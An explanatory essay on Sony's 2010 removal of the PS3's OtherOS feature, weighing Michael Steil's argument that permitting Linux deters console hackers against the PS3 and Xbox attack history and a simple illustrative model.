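# Homebrew demand, Sony's removal of OtherOS from the PlayStation 3, and why people attack consoles

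## What OtherOS was and how consoles restrict software

Sony's games division, Sony Computer Entertainment, released the PlayStation 3 (PS3) home video game console in November 2006. Early models had an unusual feature, OtherOS, that let owners install Linux or another operating system and use the console as a general-purpose computer. Sony left OtherOS out of a redesigned model in September 2009 and removed it from older consoles with a software update on 1 April 2010. Over the next nine months or so, hackers broke the console's protection, which had held for close to four years. Some of those hackers and some security researchers think the events are connected. They believe the most skilled attackers have little reason to attack a console if its owners may run Linux or their own programs on it.

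### Why makers lock their consoles

A games console is a computer, and its differences from a desktop PC are largely commercial. Makers tend to sell consoles cheaply, sometimes below cost, and earn the money back from licence fees that publishers pay on the games they sell. The PS3 was an extreme case. One estimate at launch put the cost of building the 60 GB model at about $840, against a shop price of $599, and Sony later acknowledged losses of roughly $3.3 billion on PS3 hardware up to the middle of 2008. A company that relies on game sales to recover such losses needs to control which programs run on its consoles. If anyone could publish without a licence, the maker would lose its fees, and if owners could play copied games, publishers would lose income too.

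Console makers usually control which software can run by requiring signed code. When a publisher finishes a game, the console maker creates a signature by computing a short numerical fingerprint of the program and transforming it with a secret key that never leaves the company. Every console holds a matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot produce them. Before running the game, the console computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the signed one. If even one byte has changed, the two differ and the game does not start. Consoles check their own system software the same way when they switch on, with each layer checking the next before running it.

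This blocks Linux and homebrew, the programs that hobbyists write and run without the maker's licence. Neither is signed, and the check rejects unsigned programs regardless of their purpose.

Copied games are a slightly different matter. A perfect copy of a game includes the maker's genuine signature, so the signature check alone would let it through. What stops it is a second test, which establishes that the disc in the drive is an original, and the system software carries out that test. A pirate who wants to remove it has to alter the system software, and altered system software no longer matches its own signature. The signature check therefore protects the disc check. (There are ways around this. On some consoles pirates have tampered with the disc drive and left the signatures alone.)

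A hobbyist who wants to run Linux and a pirate who wants free games often need the same vulnerability. Someone who defeats the signature check to run his own programs has done most of the work needed to run copied games. A break, meaning a public and usable defeat of a console's protection, can allow homebrew, piracy or both, and a break that allows only homebrew easily becomes one that allows both. So it matters a good deal who is trying to break into a console and what kind of access they would settle for.

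### What OtherOS allowed

Sony built OtherOS into the PS3 as a deliberate exception to the usual restrictions on console software. In May 2006, six months before the launch, Izumi Kawanishi, then head of Sony's network system development, said that the company wanted individuals as well as licensed studios to create things for the PS3. His remark appears in the *First Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, which four owners filed against Sony after it removed OtherOS. The complaint is partisan, but it reproduces much of Sony's own publicity, including "Open Platform for PlayStation 3", a web page that the console's printed manual directed owners to. That page described a PS3 with Linux as an "entry-level personal computer" and linked to four versions of Linux: Yellow Dog, openSUSE, Fedora and Ubuntu. Owners started the installation from the console's ordinary menus, set aside part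 of the hard disk for the other system, and chose which of the two should start by default.

Sony did not check what the owner installed in that space. It relied instead on a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system that decides which hardware the operating system may use. An operating system ordinarily controls the disk and the network card directly. Sony's *Linux Kernel Overview* (2008) explains that Linux on the PS3 ran on top of the hypervisor and had to go through it to use most of the hardware. To read a file from the hard disk, Linux made a request from a short list (open, close, read, write and a few more), the hypervisor carried it out, and Linux received a signal when the data had arrived. The hypervisor rejected certain commands to the Blu-ray drive for security reasons. Linux could read the console's clock but not set it. It could use a few parts, such as the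 USB controllers, directly.

Sony therefore let owners run any program of their own under OtherOS, but limited what those programs could access. Anyone who installed Linux could also write programs that sent as many requests as they liked directly to the hypervisor and study the results, which mattered for what happened afterwards. On a fully locked console, an attacker has to find a flaw before running any code of their own.

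Within Sony's restrictions, owners could use most of the PS3's processor, the Cell. It combined one general-purpose core with eight small, fast units for arithmetic, called "synergistic processing elements" or SPEs. Sony disabled one SPE in every console so that it could use chips with a single defective unit. Sony's virtualization software occupied another, according to *Sony PS3 Cluster (IBM Cell BE)*, a page by the computer science department at North Carolina State University, which ran Linux on a group of PS3s. Linux could use the other six. Licensed game studios also had six, so for pure calculation a hobbyist with a free copy of Fedora had about as much computing power as a professional developer.

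OtherOS was much more limited for graphics. The PS3 had a separate Nvidia graphics chip, the RSX, and the hypervisor blocked Linux from using it directly. Sony said in a 2008 document that direct access was not allowed "currently" and that Linux had no hardware acceleration, so programs had to draw the screen in ordinary memory without the chip's help. That was enough for a desktop, a word processor or a good deal of video, but not for most games with complex 3D scenes. The document gives no reason for the restriction, but it was probably commercial. With full use of the graphics chip, a studio could have written PS3 games for Linux without paying a licence fee. The keenest OtherOS users still wanted that access, and some found a way to use part of the chip's 3D functions, but Sony blocked it in version 2.10 of the firmware, the console's built-in system software.

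### What people used it for

The best-documented users were researchers, who noticed that Sony was selling a very fast processor at a very low price. In *The PlayStation 3 for high-performance scientific computing*, Kurzak, Buttari and colleagues (2008) expected the console to be the cheapest Cell-based system on the market. Its chip was the same as the one in expensive IBM servers, but with two fewer SPEs. They also pointed out that Linux could reach the network card through the hypervisor, which made it practical to join many consoles into a cluster that worked as one larger computer.

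The cluster at NC State had nine consoles and was running by 3 January 2007, less than seven weeks after the PS3 went on sale in North America. Other clusters were far bigger. The United States Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, began by linking 336 PS3s. Linderman (2010), in *Architectural Considerations for a 500 TFLOPS Heterogeneous HPC*, put that machine's cost at $361,000, 37 per cent of it for the consoles, and its peak speed at about 53 trillion arithmetic operations a second.

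The laboratory then built a successor, Condor, in a two-million-dollar project. *Integration, Development and Performance of the 500 TFLOPS Heterogeneous Cluster (Condor)* (Barnell, Wu and Linderman, 2013) described a system of 1,716 PS3s, with conventional servers and graphics processors, that could reach 500 trillion operations a second. An earlier Air Force announcement, *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010), gave the number of PS3 processors as 1,760. The lower figure is probably right, because the engineers attached 22 consoles to each of 78 servers, which makes 1,716. Condor produced radar images of city-sized areas, refreshed once a second, and read scanned text at 16 to 20 pages a second.

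The PS3's attraction was its price. Barnell and colleagues compared a $380 PS3 with a $3,000 server node on the radar work. The console took about one and a half times as long, but it cost roughly a fifth as much for the same rate of calculation and used about a third of the power. Sony may not have welcomed such customers, because a laboratory that buys 1,700 consoles to process radar data does not buy games for them.

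These clusters are good evidence that OtherOS was a working feature that serious users relied on, but weaker evidence about console security. A physicist or an Air Force engineer with a budget was unlikely to attack a hypervisor, whether or not Sony allowed Linux. The argument that OtherOS protected the PS3 is about a much smaller and less visible group, the hobbyists who had the skill to break its security.

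### The Slim and firmware 3.21

Sony withdrew the feature in two steps. It first left OtherOS out of the PS3 Slim, a smaller and cheaper model that went on sale in September 2009. Sony did not explain why when it announced the model. Owners of older consoles kept the feature, so for about seven months the change affected only new buyers.

The second step affected machines that people already owned. At the end of March 2010, PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) announced that the next version of the system software would disable "Install Other OS" on 1 April. It cited "security concerns" but said little more about them. The Slim came out before this update, though later accounts sometimes confuse the order. Fortune (2016), for instance, mentioned the Slim after the update, as though it were an additional insult. The order matters because any claim that the removal caused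 something depends on what had already happened by then.

Nobody had to install version 3.21. An owner who did install it lost OtherOS, along with access to any files in the Linux part of the hard disk, and PlayStation Blog advised Linux users to back up their data beforehand. An owner who refused it kept Linux and gave up the following:

- signing in to the PlayStation Network, Sony's online service, and with it online play and chat;
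- any game or Blu-ray film that required version 3.21 or later;
- copy-protected videos stored on a home media server;
- whatever new features and improvements Sony added from then on.

This choice hurt some owners more than others. In 2011 a judge dismissed the owners' lawsuit, though an appeal court later partly reversed his ruling. He thought that owners who refused the update had not lost very much. GameSpot's *Judge dismisses Sony 'Other OS' suit* quoted him as saying that they still had "fully-functioning devices" that could play games from discs or serve as computers. That was roughly true on 1 April 2010 for someone who never played online, but it became less true with every new game that needed newer firmware. Of the four owners behind the complaint, two updated and two refused, and one who refused said he had lost access to the money in his PlayStation Network account.

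The research clusters did not need online play, so they could stay on the old firmware until a console broke. The Air Force laboratory complained that consoles it sent to Sony for repair came back with firmware that no longer allowed OtherOS, which made failed machines hard to replace.

Some owners wanted to keep both Linux and the PlayStation Network on the same console, as they had in March. Sony offered them no way to do so. Those with the skill could try to regain whichever one they had lost by defeating the console's protection.

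People usually make two claims about this history together. The first is that allowing Linux protected the PS3, because from 2006 onwards the people most able to break it already had most of what they wanted and so left it alone. The second is that Sony provoked the attacks by removing OtherOS, which turned contented users into opponents. Either claim could be true without the other. The PS3 might have lasted because its design was hard to attack, or because few people tried for reasons unrelated to Linux, and the removal might still have turned users against Sony. Or OtherOS might have prevented attacks for three years, and the attacks might then have begun for some other reason.

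The dates are a problem for the simplest version of the second claim, because at least one attack preceded the update that supposedly provoked the attackers. Three days before firmware 3.21 came out, *PS3 update removes Linux support* (Martin, 2010) reported speculation that Sony was reacting to a recent, partial hack of the console. That hack did, however, come after the release of the Slim.

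## The argument that permitted Linux keeps a console unbroken

The idea that Linux can protect a console is older than the PS3. It owes most to Michael Steil, a programmer who founded the Xbox Linux Project in 2002 to run Linux on Microsoft's first console. In December 2005 he spoke at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hackers' conference in Germany, about how Microsoft had failed to keep people like him out. *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) lists mostly technical errors, but the sixth is that Microsoft used one security system against attackers who wanted quite different things.

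### One lock for everyone

The Xbox was close to an ordinary PC, with an Intel processor and a hard disk, and by 2005 it cost $149. Steil thought Microsoft wanted to keep Linux, homebrew and copied games off it for commercial reasons. A single rule blocked all three by limiting the console to software that came from Microsoft on its original medium.

Steil acknowledged that a single security system is simpler to build than several and offers fewer points to attack. But it also meant, in his words, "3 times more attackers". Linux enthusiasts, homebrew developers and people who copied games had little else in common, but they all had to break the same system, and each group could use whatever the others found.

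His history of the Xbox gives an example. Andrew Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, built a device that read a secret key as it passed between two chips inside the console, and he published his findings. Other people then noticed that the console's start-up check did not detect tampering. The check looked only at the last four bytes of the decrypted data, which Microsoft had expected any tampering to alter. But its cipher, RC4, decrypts each byte separately, so changing one byte does not affect the ones after it. Companies used the flaw to sell modchips, small add-on circuits that let an Xbox run both homebrew and copied games. The Linux developers, in turn, used modified consoles to search games for further flaws, so the groups built on each other's work without having to agree on a goal.

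Steil contrasted the Xbox with the PlayStation 2, on which Sony officially supported Linux. Linux hackers left that console alone, he wrote, so fewer people attacked it and Sony gained time. He argued that "when you are fair, people don't fight you," and advised console makers to find out what each group wanted and provide as much of it as they could without harming themselves.

The comparison supports a weaker claim than the slogan makes. Steil allowed that the Xbox may have been hacked first because its security was the worst of the three big consoles of the day, and the rest of his paper makes that very plausible. For example, Microsoft switched from AMD to Intel processors late in development and apparently never retested a safeguard that worked only on AMD's. A much smaller group could probably have hacked a console with that many flaws quickly. Steil also didn't count the attackers,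 so "3 times" is a figure of speech.

### The offer to Microsoft in 2003

The Xbox Linux Project had tried to act on this reasoning before Steil wrote it down. In February 2003 its organisers published an open letter asking Microsoft to sign their version of Linux, so that it would run on an unmodified Xbox. Becker (2003), in *Xbox Linux group seeks Microsoft seal*, reported that they expected to pay for the signature and had pointed out that Microsoft could itself claim up to $100,000 from a prize the founder of a Linux company had offered for getting Linux to run this way. A Microsoft representative replied that the console's security was needed to protect game developers from piracy.

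By then the project had a working exploit to bargain with. Steil wrote that it had the exploit in January 2003 and that it used a doctored saved game to take over the console. The members then looked for a way to open the Xbox to Linux and homebrew without opening it to copied games. They offered to help Microsoft close the security holes quietly if Microsoft would work with them on a permitted way to run Linux, but according to Steil, Microsoft ignored them.

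Steil told the story as the project's own, but reports from that summer attributed the final approach to a group called Free-X. Slashdot's *Xbox Linux Made Possible Without a Modchip* (2003) reproduced its terms. Free-X offered Microsoft:

- a summary of all its attacks, including unreleased ones, with the source code;
- a signed promise not to disclose them;
- further research for Microsoft alone, and help with the Xbox's future security.

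In return, Free-X asked for a signed Linux loader, technical documentation, legal protection and a refund of some costs. According to The Register's *Hacker group releases software-only Xbox mod details*, the group claimed that a Microsoft representative had cancelled a meeting at the last minute. Free-X published its exploit in early July 2003.

Even some sympathisers disliked this. A Slashdot commenter who said he had been very active in Xbox Linux until a few weeks earlier called it an attempt to "chisel money and personal advantage". The Register called it blackmail, and argued that some other group would have found the flaw anyway, so Free-X's silence was worth little to Microsoft. If that is right, a deal with one group of hobbyists protects a console only until someone else finds the same flaw.

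Microsoft also had a commercial reason to refuse. GamesIndustry.biz's *Xbox hacker group threatens Microsoft over Linux* suggested that official Linux might hurt the company more than piracy did. People would buy the Xbox as a cheap PC or media player, and Microsoft would lose money on each console, in effect subsidising a competitor to Windows.

In a report quoted in the forum thread *Xbox busted wide open*, the researchers told ZDNet Australia that a signed loader would not let anyone play pirated games, whereas their exploit would. The claim about the loader was probably optimistic. The Xbox had no hypervisor, and even its games ran with full control of the hardware. Linux started by a signed loader would presumably have had the same control, and a pirate could have used it to load altered system software. Sony could offer Linux more safely on the PS3 because it could run Linux under a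 hypervisor.

Microsoft never accepted, so nobody learned whether permitting Linux would have kept other attackers out of the Xbox. But the episode shows that some capable hackers would have settled for much less than a full break. They also tried to make their releases hard to use for copied games. One later version ran only programs signed by Microsoft or by the project, which kept its own key secret. Steil expected such measures only to delay pirates.

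The affair reached a policy audience in June 2006 through *Freeing the Xbox*, a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Its author found it hard to object to the project on copyright grounds, since the project's members wanted to run lawful software on hardware they had bought and had tried to hinder copying. The author thought the real conflict was over Microsoft's pricing, and asked whether public policy should stop people from running Linux to protect a business model that relied on game sales; the author's instinct was that it should not.

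David Treadwell, a Microsoft employee commenting in a personal capacity, argued the other side. If Microsoft could not keep Linux off a subsidised Xbox, he wrote, it would probably cut the subsidy. The console would then cost about as much as a PC, so gamers would pay more and Linux users would gain nothing. The author accepted that prices might shift this way, but noted that razor companies sell cheap razors and expensive blades without any law against rival blades. Another commenter doubted that there were enough hobbyists to affect Microsoft's profits.

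The post says that people who physically hold a device can nearly always gain control of it. It does not claim that permitting Linux would have kept the Xbox secure. The post is useful mainly for showing that Steil's advice has a financial cost. A maker that sells consoles below cost loses money on each one a Linux user buys, whatever it gains in security.

### "Linux Is Inevitable"

Steil applied the argument to the PS3 in December 2007, thirteen months after its launch. He presented a short segment called "Linux Is Inevitable" in *Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard*, a talk he gave with Felix Domke at the same conference. Domke described how he had broken the Xbox 360. Steil claimed that any locked-down system eventually gets hacked, and supported this with a table of a dozen devices. The PS3 was the only one he marked as still unhacked.

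Steil discussed OtherOS mainly in *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010), a blog post he wrote after hackers had begun to break the PS3's security. He argued that the console had lasted so long because OtherOS, even with its limits, removed most of hackers' reason to attack it. He also claimed that people had hacked every device in his original table to run Linux or homebrew, not copied games. In his account, piracy followed as a side effect because the same security system blocked both homebrew and copied games.

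Steil made his claim about the PlayStation 2 a year before the PS3 went on sale, so he did not invent the theory to fit the later break. But in 2007, thirteen months without a break was weak evidence, and the first product to open the PS3 to copied games fit his theory poorly. It was PSJailbreak, a USB device that a company announced in August 2010 and sold for money. Steil conceded that this was the first time a company had opened a console before hobbyists did, and the first time piracy seemed to be a key motive. He thought the removal of OtherOS might have been another motive, and that earlier hobbyist work might have helped.

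He nevertheless wrote that if Sony had kept OtherOS, the PS3 would have been "the first system to not get hacked. At all."

Readers of the post objected at once. One, who signed himself John, insisted that people had done almost all such hacks for piracy and that homebrew gave the hacks publicity and legal cover. He claimed to have released one himself, adding anti-piracy features only for his own protection. An anonymous claim is poor evidence, but a hacker who wants free games does have good reason to say that he wants Linux, so stated motives should be treated with caution.

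Others pointed to the Xbox 360. In 2006, before anyone could run homebrew on it, pirates altered the software in its disc drive so that the console accepted copied games. Domke replied that this was a separate hack, which did not open the system, and that Steil had left it out, but he agreed that piracy had motivated it. That weakens the claim that pirates merely follow hobbyists, since on the Xbox 360 they found their own way to play copied games. Domke named PlayStation 2 hacking as another probable exception, although Steil had used that console to show that allowing Linux delays hacking.

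Domke's own conclusion was more modest than Steil's. He thought a maker could avoid "a lot of 'hack momentum'" by allowing homebrew, and would create it by taking homebrew away. This seems more defensible because it requires only that permission reduce the number of attackers and slow them down, not that pirates give up.

The idea spread quickly at the end of 2010. The Escapist's *Hacker Group Gives Video Tour of PS3 Security System* reported that fail0verflow, the group that had just exposed much of the PS3's security, gave the same explanation for why the console had gone unbroken for so long. In January 2011 Open Rights Group's *A hacker's playground* called the removal an own goal and repeated the line that Linux is inevitable. Most of these people belonged to the same circle of console hackers and had an interest in being allowed to run Linux, so their agreement should count for less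 than agreement among independent observers.

### How permission could protect a console

Several different effects are mixed together in these texts, and they depend on different facts.

The simplest explanation is that skilled hobbyists stay away. Few people can defeat a modern console, and if many of them only want a computer to program, a maker that provides one loses many of its most capable opponents. This works only to the extent that the permitted Linux satisfies them. OtherOS blocked access to the graphics chip, so anyone who wanted to write fast 3D programs still had a reason to attack the console.

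Permitting Linux may also stop hobbyists and pirates from building on each other's partial results. A key, a memory dump or a description of the start-up code is no use to someone who just wants free games, but it can save the next attacker months. On the Xbox, hobbyists and pirates had to defeat the same protection, so every partial result helped both groups. Steil's remedy was to separate the two purposes. If owners can run Linux without touching the part of the system that protects games, what they learn from using it is less likely to help a pirate. Even if hobbyists do attack the console, they may not break the protection on games.

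Hobbyists also supply pirates with finished exploits, because they usually publish their work free of charge and pirates can adapt it. The developer of Free-X's exploit wrote that his code would not run copied games, but that changing it to do so was "not very hard". xboxdevwiki's *Historical Xbox Linux* describes how people made the early Xbox exploits for Linux, but other users soon turned them to different purposes and Linux remained a niche. fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015* similarly complained that pirates had long been "riding on the coattails of homebrew".

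Domke offered a reason why pirates might depend on hobbyists. Finding a flaw takes luck as well as money, so a business that pays for the search may get nothing. Once hobbyists have shown that a console can be broken, the risk falls and investment makes sense. If he is right, removing the hobbyists takes away both some labour and the demonstration that draws in commercial pirates. PSJailbreak is an obvious counterexample, although its makers may have learned from earlier hobbyist attacks.

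After fail0verflow published its PS3 exploits, practically the only people who used them were interested in piracy, and restored Linux drew little interest beyond those who had already used OtherOS. This suggests that the hobbyists were a small group, and that a console maker who satisfies them still faces most of the demand for exploits. It does not refute Steil's argument, which concerns the few people who find flaws rather than the many who use them.

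### Permitted code as a foothold

The opposing argument is that permitted Linux gives an attacker a starting point inside the system. The Xbox offered no such starting point. Its owners could not run their own code, so hackers first had to trick a licensed program into running it. According to Steil's slides (2005), one member of the team, David Jilli, tried games in alphabetical order, looking for one that mishandled its saved files. On a PS3 with OtherOS, an owner could skip this step and start probing the hypervisor immediately.

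People did use OtherOS to attack the console. *Console Hacking 2010* (2010), the slides from fail0verflow's talk, includes an exploit of the PS3's graphics chip through OtherOS in its timeline of attacks, and the hacker George Hotz attacked the hypervisor from OtherOS. In *Sony Playstation*, a post to an Ubuntu mailing list, Knauer (2010) argued that Sony had feared just this kind of attack and preferred to drop a feature it cared little about. He was guessing at Sony's thinking, but the technical worry was sound.

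Permitted Linux gives attackers a foothold, but they still have to defeat the hypervisor to break the console. The foothold saves work for those who still want to attack once the hobbyists are content, namely pirates and people who attack consoles for the challenge. Permitting Linux therefore reduces the number of attackers but makes each remaining one more effective.

### A simple model of the trade-off

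A little arithmetic helps show when one effect outweighs the other. The example below is an illustration with made-up numbers, and none of the people above proposed it.

Suppose that a break takes E person-years of skilled work. Each year hobbyists who want Linux or homebrew supply h person-years, pirates supply p, and challenge-seekers supply c. If they all build on one another's results, the console lasts for

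T = E / (h + p + c) years.

Now suppose the maker permits Linux. A share s of the hobbyists' effort disappears, and the foothold cuts the necessary work by a share f. The console then lasts for

(1 − f) · E / (h + p + c − s·h) years.

This is longer than T only if f is less than s·h / (h + p + c), the fraction of all attacking effort that permission removes. So permission helps if it removes a larger fraction of the attackers' effort than of the work they have to do.

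Take E = 12, s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, and compare a console that attracts mostly hobbyists with one that attracts mostly pirates:

| | Mostly hobbyists | Mostly pirates |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly effort (h, p, c) | 6, 2, 2 | 1, 8, 1 |
| Share of effort that permission removes | 54% | 9% |
| Share of work that the foothold saves | 20% | 20% |
| Lifetime without permitted Linux | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| Lifetime with permitted Linux | about 2.1 years | about 1.05 years |

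The two consoles are equally hard to break and face the same total effort, but permitting Linux keeps one unbroken for most of a year longer and the other for about two months less. So the argument between Steil and his critics over motives matters. If hobbyists do most of the skilled work, as Steil and Domke believed, permitting Linux is worthwhile even though it gives attackers a modest foothold. If John was right about who does the work, it gets the console broken slightly sooner.

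The formula assumes that everyone pools results. If the pirates and challenge-seekers in the hobbyist-heavy case stopped sharing findings with each other after the hobbyists left, each group would need 4.8 years, instead of the 2.1 they would need together. Much of the benefit of permitting Linux could therefore come from breaking up the collaboration that Steil described on the Xbox.

It also treats hacking as steady labour, whereas Domke stressed luck. If a break can instead come at any moment, with a chance proportional to the effort, the same formula gives the average lifetime, but individual consoles vary widely around it. About one console in 28 would last four years if the average were 1.2 years, and about one in seven if it were 2.1. A single console surviving for four years, as the PS3 nearly did, is therefore some evidence for a protective effect, but it could also happen by chance.

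Steil's claim that the PS3 would never have been broken requires much stronger assumptions. Even if permitting Linux stopped every hobbyist from attacking and created no foothold, the hobbyist-heavy console would last three years, because other people would still put in four person-years of effort each year. For a console to stay unbroken until after it leaves the market, pirates and challenge-seekers have to be very few, or unable to break it without hobbyists. Steil believed something close to this about pirates, but the Xbox 360's disc drive and PSJailbreak are both evidence against his view.

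In the model, withdrawing permission to run Linux brings the hobbyists back, but attackers keep part of their foothold because they retain what they learned about the hypervisor and can leave an old console on its old firmware. In the hobbyist-heavy case, a fresh attack would then take 9.6 person-years, or a little under a year for ten people. A console that had never allowed Linux would have lasted 1.2 years. The estimate for the fresh attack makes no allowance for anger or for work the attackers had already done while Linux was available.

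## The PlayStation 3 attacks in order, and the motives the attackers gave

People were already attacking the limits on the PS3's graphics chip about a year after launch, when every console still had OtherOS. George Hotz, the first person known to have defeated the hypervisor, did it from inside OtherOS, about ten weeks before Sony removed the feature from older consoles. These attacks don't fit the model above, in which hobbyists leave a console alone while its maker permits Linux and return to attacking it when the maker withdraws that permission.

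An attacker's options depended on which layer of software the attack reached. fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2010* shows games running on top of Sony's operating system (GameOS), which ran on top of the hypervisor. An attacker who controlled GameOS could switch off the disc check and play copied games, and one who controlled the hypervisor could in principle do almost anything. A chain of small loader programs decrypted and checked all these layers before they ran, and Sony could not replace the first loader on consoles it had already sold.

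| Date | Event | Layer reached | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Graphics-chip exploit, run from OtherOS | The hypervisor's limits on the graphics chip | 3D graphics in Linux |
| September 2009 | Sony sells the Slim without OtherOS | | |
| January 2010 | Hotz's exploit, run from OtherOS | Hypervisor | Research, but no ready way to run homebrew or copied games |
| 1 April 2010 | Firmware 3.21 removes OtherOS from older consoles | | |
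| August 2010 | PS Jailbreak, a commercial USB device, and free copies of it | GameOS | Homebrew and piracy |
| December 2010 | fail0verflow's talk | Loaders and signing keys | Homebrew, and piracy once others built on it |
| January 2011 | Hotz publishes a key | First loader | Homebrew, and piracy once others built on it |

### The graphics-chip exploit

The first attack in fail0verflow's timeline was the graphics-chip exploit that Sony blocked in December 2007 with firmware 2.10. PSDevWiki's *Bugs & Vulnerabilities*, a list that PS3 hackers maintain, describes it as giving full access to the chip. Neither PSDevWiki nor fail0verflow names the people responsible, so we can only infer their motive. The exploit made Linux better at 3D graphics but didn't help anyone get free games, so its makers were almost certainly hobbyists who already had Linux and wanted more from it.

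So permission to run Linux did not satisfy everyone, even early on. But what followed fits better with the idea that OtherOS protected the console. Firmware 2.10 took 3D graphics away from OtherOS users, much as firmware 3.21 later took away OtherOS itself, yet fail0verflow listed no further attack until Hotz's, two years afterwards. If losing a capability were enough to provoke a break, one might have expected it in 2008. The earlier loss was smaller, though, since Sony had never promised 3D graphics under Linux and everything else in OtherOS still worked.

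Some attempts had nothing to do with OtherOS. PSDevWiki lists flaws in how two games, *Resistance: Fall of Man* and *Warhawk*, fetched updates over a network. Sony fixed both flaws. A group called Team Ice reportedly used the *Resistance* flaw to run the PS3's first homebrew, though this is poorly documented. The episode is a reason to doubt the claim, which The Escapist attributed to fail0verflow, that nobody was actually trying until Sony removed OtherOS.

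### Hotz attacks the hypervisor

Hotz, an American known online as geohot, became famous at 17 for unlocking the iPhone so that it would work on any phone network. According to *Machine Politics*, Kushner's (2012) profile in The New Yorker, people often sent Hotz devices to see whether he could hack them, and in 2009 someone mailed him a PS3 and challenged him to be the first to crack it. On 26 December 2009, Hotz wrote on his blog that the console had been on sale for over three years without anyone hacking it, and that it was "time for that to change". Four weeks later he wrote that he had hacked it.

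His method combined a program running under OtherOS with hardware that disturbed the console's memory. The Register's *Once impenetrable PS3 cracked wide open* reported that he spent the first three weeks trying to reach the memory directly before realising that software alone would not be enough. He then used hardware to gain limited access and software to extend it until he could read and change the system's memory. In the note he later published with the code, quoted in Gizmodo's *PS3 Hacked, Exploit Is Now Available for Your Illicit Pleasure*, he described the access as coming "from OtherOS".

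Hotz's attack is the clearest case of OtherOS serving as a foothold. With Linux running, he could send requests to the hypervisor, see which it refused and try again. Kushner writes that Hotz spent long nights doing this. A hacker called Graf Chokolo later worked on OtherOS++, an unofficial and less restricted replacement, and recommended it as "very useful for HV [hypervisor] hacking", according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers revive OtherOS feature*.

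To run the exploit, Hotz had to open the console and attach extra hardware. He told The Register that it took about 15 minutes and often failed. MCV's *Hacker releases PS3 exploit* noted that it could not yet run homebrew or pirated code. The exploit was public but hardly usable, so it does not count as a break. It was useful to other researchers, who could now copy the hypervisor out of memory and study it.

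Hotz explained his motives to BBC News and The Register that month. BBC News' *PS3 'hacked' by iPhone cracker* gave them as "curiosity" and "opening up the platform". He said he owned one PS3 game and had never really played it. He told The Register, "Personally, it's a win for me just to do it." He mentioned that an open PS3 could run other operating systems, homemade games and older PlayStation 2 titles, and he told both outlets that piracy did not interest him. Neither report includes a complaint from him about the Slim.

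He had no personal loss to complain about, either. His exploit ran from OtherOS, so his own console had the feature, and he had tested the code only on firmware 2.42, a version from 2008. He used the permitted Linux to attack the console because he enjoyed the problem, which makes him one of the model's challenge-seekers.

### Whether he released the exploit

Hotz did release this first exploit, though BBC News' *iPhone hacker publishes secret Sony PlayStation 3 key* wrongly stated a year later that he never had. Engadget's *PlayStation 3 exploit released, hackers rejoice* reported the release on 26 January 2010 and gave the firmware version he had tested. Kotaku's *Jailbreak hacker releases his PS3 exploit to the public* and The Independent's *iPhone cracker hacks PlayStation 3* also reported it, and GamesIndustry.biz's *Hotz releases PlayStation 3 hack* passed on a description of the contents,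 which included sample code. Hotz himself wrote in March about what he had considered "before releasing".

The error likely has two sources. Hotz first told The Register that he would hold the code back until it was more reliable, but changed his mind within a day or so. He also promised a different piece of software in April and never delivered it.

He said he was publishing in the interest of openness and hoped the release would "ignite the PS3 scene", because he had "a life to get back to". He handed the work to others about two months before firmware 3.21, while OtherOS still worked on every older console. Anyone who took it up in February 2010 could not have been reacting to that update, because Sony had not yet announced it.

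### Whether the Slim provoked him

One reply is that Sony had already begun to close the PS3 by then. In *Playstation 3 Hacking*, Steil attributed Hotz's attack to the absence of OtherOS from the Slim. A commenter on Hackaday (2010) was more emphatic, writing that the Slim came before Hotz's exploit and was "the reason for it", and that none of this would have happened if the Slim had kept Linux. The commenter identified himself as the sole developer of AsbestOS, a program that brought Linux back to the PS3, and other readers addressed him as marcan, the name of one of fail0verflow's speakers.

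The order is right for the finished exploit, which came nearly five months after the Slim went on sale, but it is less clear when the work began. Hotz told BBC News in January 2010 that he had started "last summer", spent three weeks analysing the hardware, and finished with two more weeks of work after a long break. Sony announced the Slim on 18 August 2009, so he could have started before or after the announcement.

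Rumours make this even less clear. According to a forum post on Neowin, someone described the Slim online in June 2009 and said it would lack OtherOS. Because this account is secondhand and nothing connects it with Hotz, the dates don't settle whether news of the Slim came first. Hotz finished the work after that news, so the Slim could have been a reason for him to return to the console in December. The reason he gave on his blog at the time was that nobody had hacked the PlayStation 3 yet.

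On 29 March 2010, after Sony had announced firmware 3.21, Hotz apologised in a post to everyone who used Linux on a PS3. He said he had considered beforehand whether releasing the exploit might endanger OtherOS, but had gone ahead because the Slim already lacked the feature and Sony apparently had no intention of including it in future products. The Hackmaster (2010) copied the post to a hacking forum in *PS3 hacked?*.

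In this account, the Slim's lack of Linux support explains why Hotz published his exploit, not why he set out to find it. Sony still bears some responsibility for what followed, because if the Slim had supported Linux, Hotz would have put more at risk by publishing and might have kept the exploit private. Sony would then have had less reason to remove OtherOS from the older consoles. In Steil's account, by contrast, the loss of Linux drove a hobbyist to attack. Hotz had every incentive to blame Sony, since he was writing to people who were angry with him. If the Slim had provoked his attack, he would probably have said so then.

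Steil and marcan were both describing another man's motives, and both already believed that closing a console invites attack. But their theory was in circulation before Sony removed OtherOS, so hackers did not invent it afterwards as an excuse. On 17 February 2010, six weeks before the removal, another member of the same forum wrote that the PS3 had probably lasted because nobody cared. He thought people who wanted emulators had Linux until Sony "went and pulled that too", which at that date could only refer to its absence from the Slim. He added that the blocked graphics chip and the pirates had already created some interest in hacking the console.

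### A promise to restore OtherOS, and a withdrawal

Firmware 3.21 changed Hotz's stated goal. He promised to restore OtherOS, and in early April he posted a video of a PS3 running modified firmware with the option restored. OSNews reported that he had kept his promise, but he had only shown the firmware. He said owners could install it without opening the console, though only from version 3.15 or earlier, so it could have helped only owners who had refused Sony's update.

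He also warned Sony that it was "potentially turning 100000+ legit users into 'hackers'", and reported that traffic to his blog had risen twentyfold after the announcement. The traffic is some evidence of anger or curiosity. The warning is a guess, and few owners could do anything about losing OtherOS. Those who could not find a flaw in the hypervisor added nothing to the skilled work of attacking it, although they did provide an audience for anyone who could.

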